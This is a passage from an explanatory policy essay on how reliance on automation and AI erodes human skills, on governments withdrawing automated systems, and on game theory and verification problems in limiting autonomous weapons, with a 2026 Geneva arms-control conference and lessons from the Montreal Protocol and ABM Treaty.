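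The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) would mean detecting adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examined.

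Loss of skill is only one possible explanation. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients in the two periods may have differed in other ways. The doctors were also much busier, with colonoscopies in the study rising from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including 734 done with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier, which suggests that something besides skill had changed. The study also could not show whether detection would recover if the centres switched the AI off, the most important question for reversibility.

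Aviation has a longer history of automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand quite well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Judging a benefit claim is mostly a mental task of this type, so a caseworker might still handle the paperwork competently after losing the ability to tell a good claim from a bad one.

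People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. In a randomised experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided this harm. The experiment covered only a few lessons with teenagers, so it is weak evidence about professionals over a career. But it suggests that an office could choose software that prompts new caseworkers for their own judgement first.

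None of these studies measured how long people take to regain a skill, which affects whether an organisation can withdraw its AI. An organisation that can manage for six months without its AI can still withdraw it if retraining staff takes three months, but not if retraining takes two years, unless it has kept the reserve of practised staff that recovery planners recommend.

### Systems that public bodies switched off

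Public bodies have abandoned automated systems many times, sometimes within days. In August 2020 England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set school-leaving grades after the pandemic prevented exams. The model lowered nearly 40 per cent of the grades teachers had proposed. Students protested, and four days after the results came out the government replaced the model's grades with the teachers' grades, except where the model's grade was higher. The change was easy because the teachers' grades were already on file and no office had come to rely on the model.

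From 2015 the Home Office used a tool to rate British visa applicants red, amber or green, partly by nationality. The department suspended it in August 2020, when the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove challenged it in court. Officials still made the visa decisions themselves, so they could continue without the ratings. The Australian government ended Robodebt's income averaging when it conceded a court case, about four years after the scheme began.

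Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab counted 61 automated systems that public bodies in Western countries had cancelled by 2022. The reasons included legal challenges, public opposition and doubts about whether the systems worked. These cases show that public bodies can withdraw automated systems, though the count does not show how many harmful ones remained in use.

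In these cases people could usually identify the harm, a court or minister had the power to stop it, and the old method, or something close to it, was still available. Future caseworkers may have no old method to return to, and the harm from a system with many small effects may never be as clear as the lowered grades were. Switching a system off also does not undo past damage. Robodebt's victims had already lived for years with debts they did not owe.

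An army may fear that if it returns to slower methods, a rival will take its territory. A welfare office doesn't face that risk, though it would have to pay more staff.

### Why both sides may adopt what neither wants

Suppose two rival states, A and B, are each deciding whether to let software launch attacks without human approval. The software reacts faster than any officer, but it might start a war by mistake. The table shows the value of each outcome to each state, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's value first.

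| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by adopting the software. If B adopts it, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by adopting. So A does better by adopting whatever B does, and B can reason in the same way. Both adopt and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Writers on structural risk find the example useful because the worse outcome comes about without anyone misusing the software or making a mistake in reasoning.

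Verification can change the result. Suppose the states promise to hold back, and inspectors have a probability p of catching a state that secretly adopts the software before it gains anything. If they catch A, B adopts the software as well and A gets only 2. If they do not, A gets 4. The average value of cheating is then:

4 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 4 − 2p

Keeping the promise is worth 3, so cheating stops being worthwhile once p is greater than one half. In this example, inspectors can therefore deter cheating by catching more than half of violations.

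Reciprocity can sustain restraint when the states face the same choice every year, but only if they detect cheating fairly quickly. If A adopts the software, it gains 1 extra point a year until B finds out. B then retaliates by adopting it too, and A loses 1 point a year compared with lasting restraint. Suppose A gives each year's result 80 per cent of the weight of the year before. If B finds out after three years, A's extra gains have a total weight of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 and its later losses 2.56, so A does better by holding back. If B takes four years, the gains come to 2.95 and the losses to 2.05, so A does better by cheating.

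The table also rests on the assumption that adopting the software alone is the best outcome. If generals distrust the software so much that adopting it alone is worth only 2.5, A prefers to hold back as long as B does. Each side then mainly needs reassurance that the other will hold back. Robert Work's remark that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did fits this version better. Leaders may not know which version describes their rival, and two states that both wanted restraint could still adopt the software for fear that the other would.

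### Checking limits on software

Nuclear inspectors have been able to measure physical properties of weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked alike from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so experts built equipment that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off, and inspectors did not have to open the missile or trust the other side's description of it.

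Nothing comparable exists for AI. Whether a drone waits for a person's approval may depend on a software setting, which its owner can change after inspectors leave. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The paper also notes that private companies lead AI development, that AI needs less visible infrastructure than nuclear weapons, and that it changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate.

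The paper, by two researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, concludes that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control, because diplomats cannot write a verifiable limit until someone invents a way to verify it. One method might be a sealed record of which software version a weapon was running and when a person approved each attack. Inspectors could examine the record afterwards without seeing how the weapon works. But a government would still worry about revealing secrets, and inspectors would need to be sure it had no other weapons without such records.

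The paper suggests it may be too early for binding limits, and discusses confidence-building measures as an earlier step. Under these measures, rivals share information to reduce the chance of a misunderstanding, but do not promise to give anything up. This could be enough for states that mainly need reassurance, but it would not restrain a state that prefers to be the only one with the weapon.

A harsher proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would have states sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. This would not require inspectors, but states would still need good information, because one that misjudged its rival's intentions might attack a harmless project.

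### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

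Most participating governments thought the existing laws of war inadequate for automated targeting, according to the legal news site Jurist. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons and raised procedural objections. Members decide by consensus, so one state can block what all the others want.

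On 21 November, states settled on a weaker text. A group of government experts will "elaborate" an international agreement in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether it should be binding only after it has been drafted. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy".

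The pace of adoption supports Meyer. The experts have two years to draft a text, while the Pentagon's strategy calls for fielding new models within 30 days of release. By 2028 more armies may have built their plans around autonomous weapons, and would then have more to lose from a ban. The 98 states could avoid the convention's consensus rule by writing a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did. Such a treaty might make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the states that build most of them.

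### What such an agreement would mean for decision support

An agreement limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Maven, because an officer approves the targets it recommends. An army could comply with a ban on such weapons by adding an officer who approves each target after two seconds.

An agreement that required "meaningful human control", as the Red Cross wants, could cover more systems if it defined the term carefully. The definition might count a person's approval as control only if they have time to examine the evidence and a real chance to refuse. Some decision-support systems would then fall under the treaty because of the way armies use them. Negotiators would have to agree on this explicitly, and the states that prefer voluntary norms are unlikely to propose it.

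Commitments that do cover decision support already exist, but all of them are voluntary.

| Effort | What participants accepted | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Senior oversight, legal review, testing and training for military AI, including decision support | China and Russia did not join |
| Summits on responsible military AI, 2023 to 2026 | Principles that keep people responsible for the use of force | China did not endorse the 2024 text, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the 2026 text |
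| Statement by presidents Biden and Xi, 2024 | People should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | No means of checking |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2024 | International law applies throughout the life of a military AI system | No new duties |

At the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. The United States did not sign, a discouraging trend given that it had launched the 2023 declaration and endorsed the 2024 text.

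An army can adopt some useful limits on decision support whatever its rivals do. For example, it can require a recent photograph of every fixed site before attacking it. The rule also keeps the army from wasting weapons on the wrong building. The payoff table applies mainly where a few seconds or minutes decide who wins, as in air defence or attacks on mobile launchers.

### Lessons from two earlier treaties

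The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of successful restraint. Every UN member has since joined, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the production and use of the main chemicals. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and a fund later helped poorer members pay for substitutes. In the payoff table, these measures made holding back cheaper and breaking ranks less attractive.

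Outsiders could also check the ban's results by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. Outsiders can't check how a targeting system ranks its targets this way. The banned chemicals also gave countries no military advantage, and by the 1990s industry had good substitutes for most uses. An army that stops using fast software may have only slower people to replace it.

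The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a closer parallel to military AI because it restrained two enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's missiles. Each feared that a good defence would encourage the other to build more missiles or strike first. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site.

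Satellites could check compliance because the large radars that missile defences need are hard to hide. In 1983 American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The satellites found it early enough to matter, because a single radar was not yet a nationwide defence. Military AI might allow less warning, since a banned software change could spread through a whole army overnight.

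The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty openly, without any secret cheating. Inspectors and satellites can expose a state that breaks its promise, but they cannot stop a state from leaving an agreement it no longer wants. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, saying that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile states that might acquire missiles, and the treaty expired in June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to cut nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty to limit the two countries' nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.
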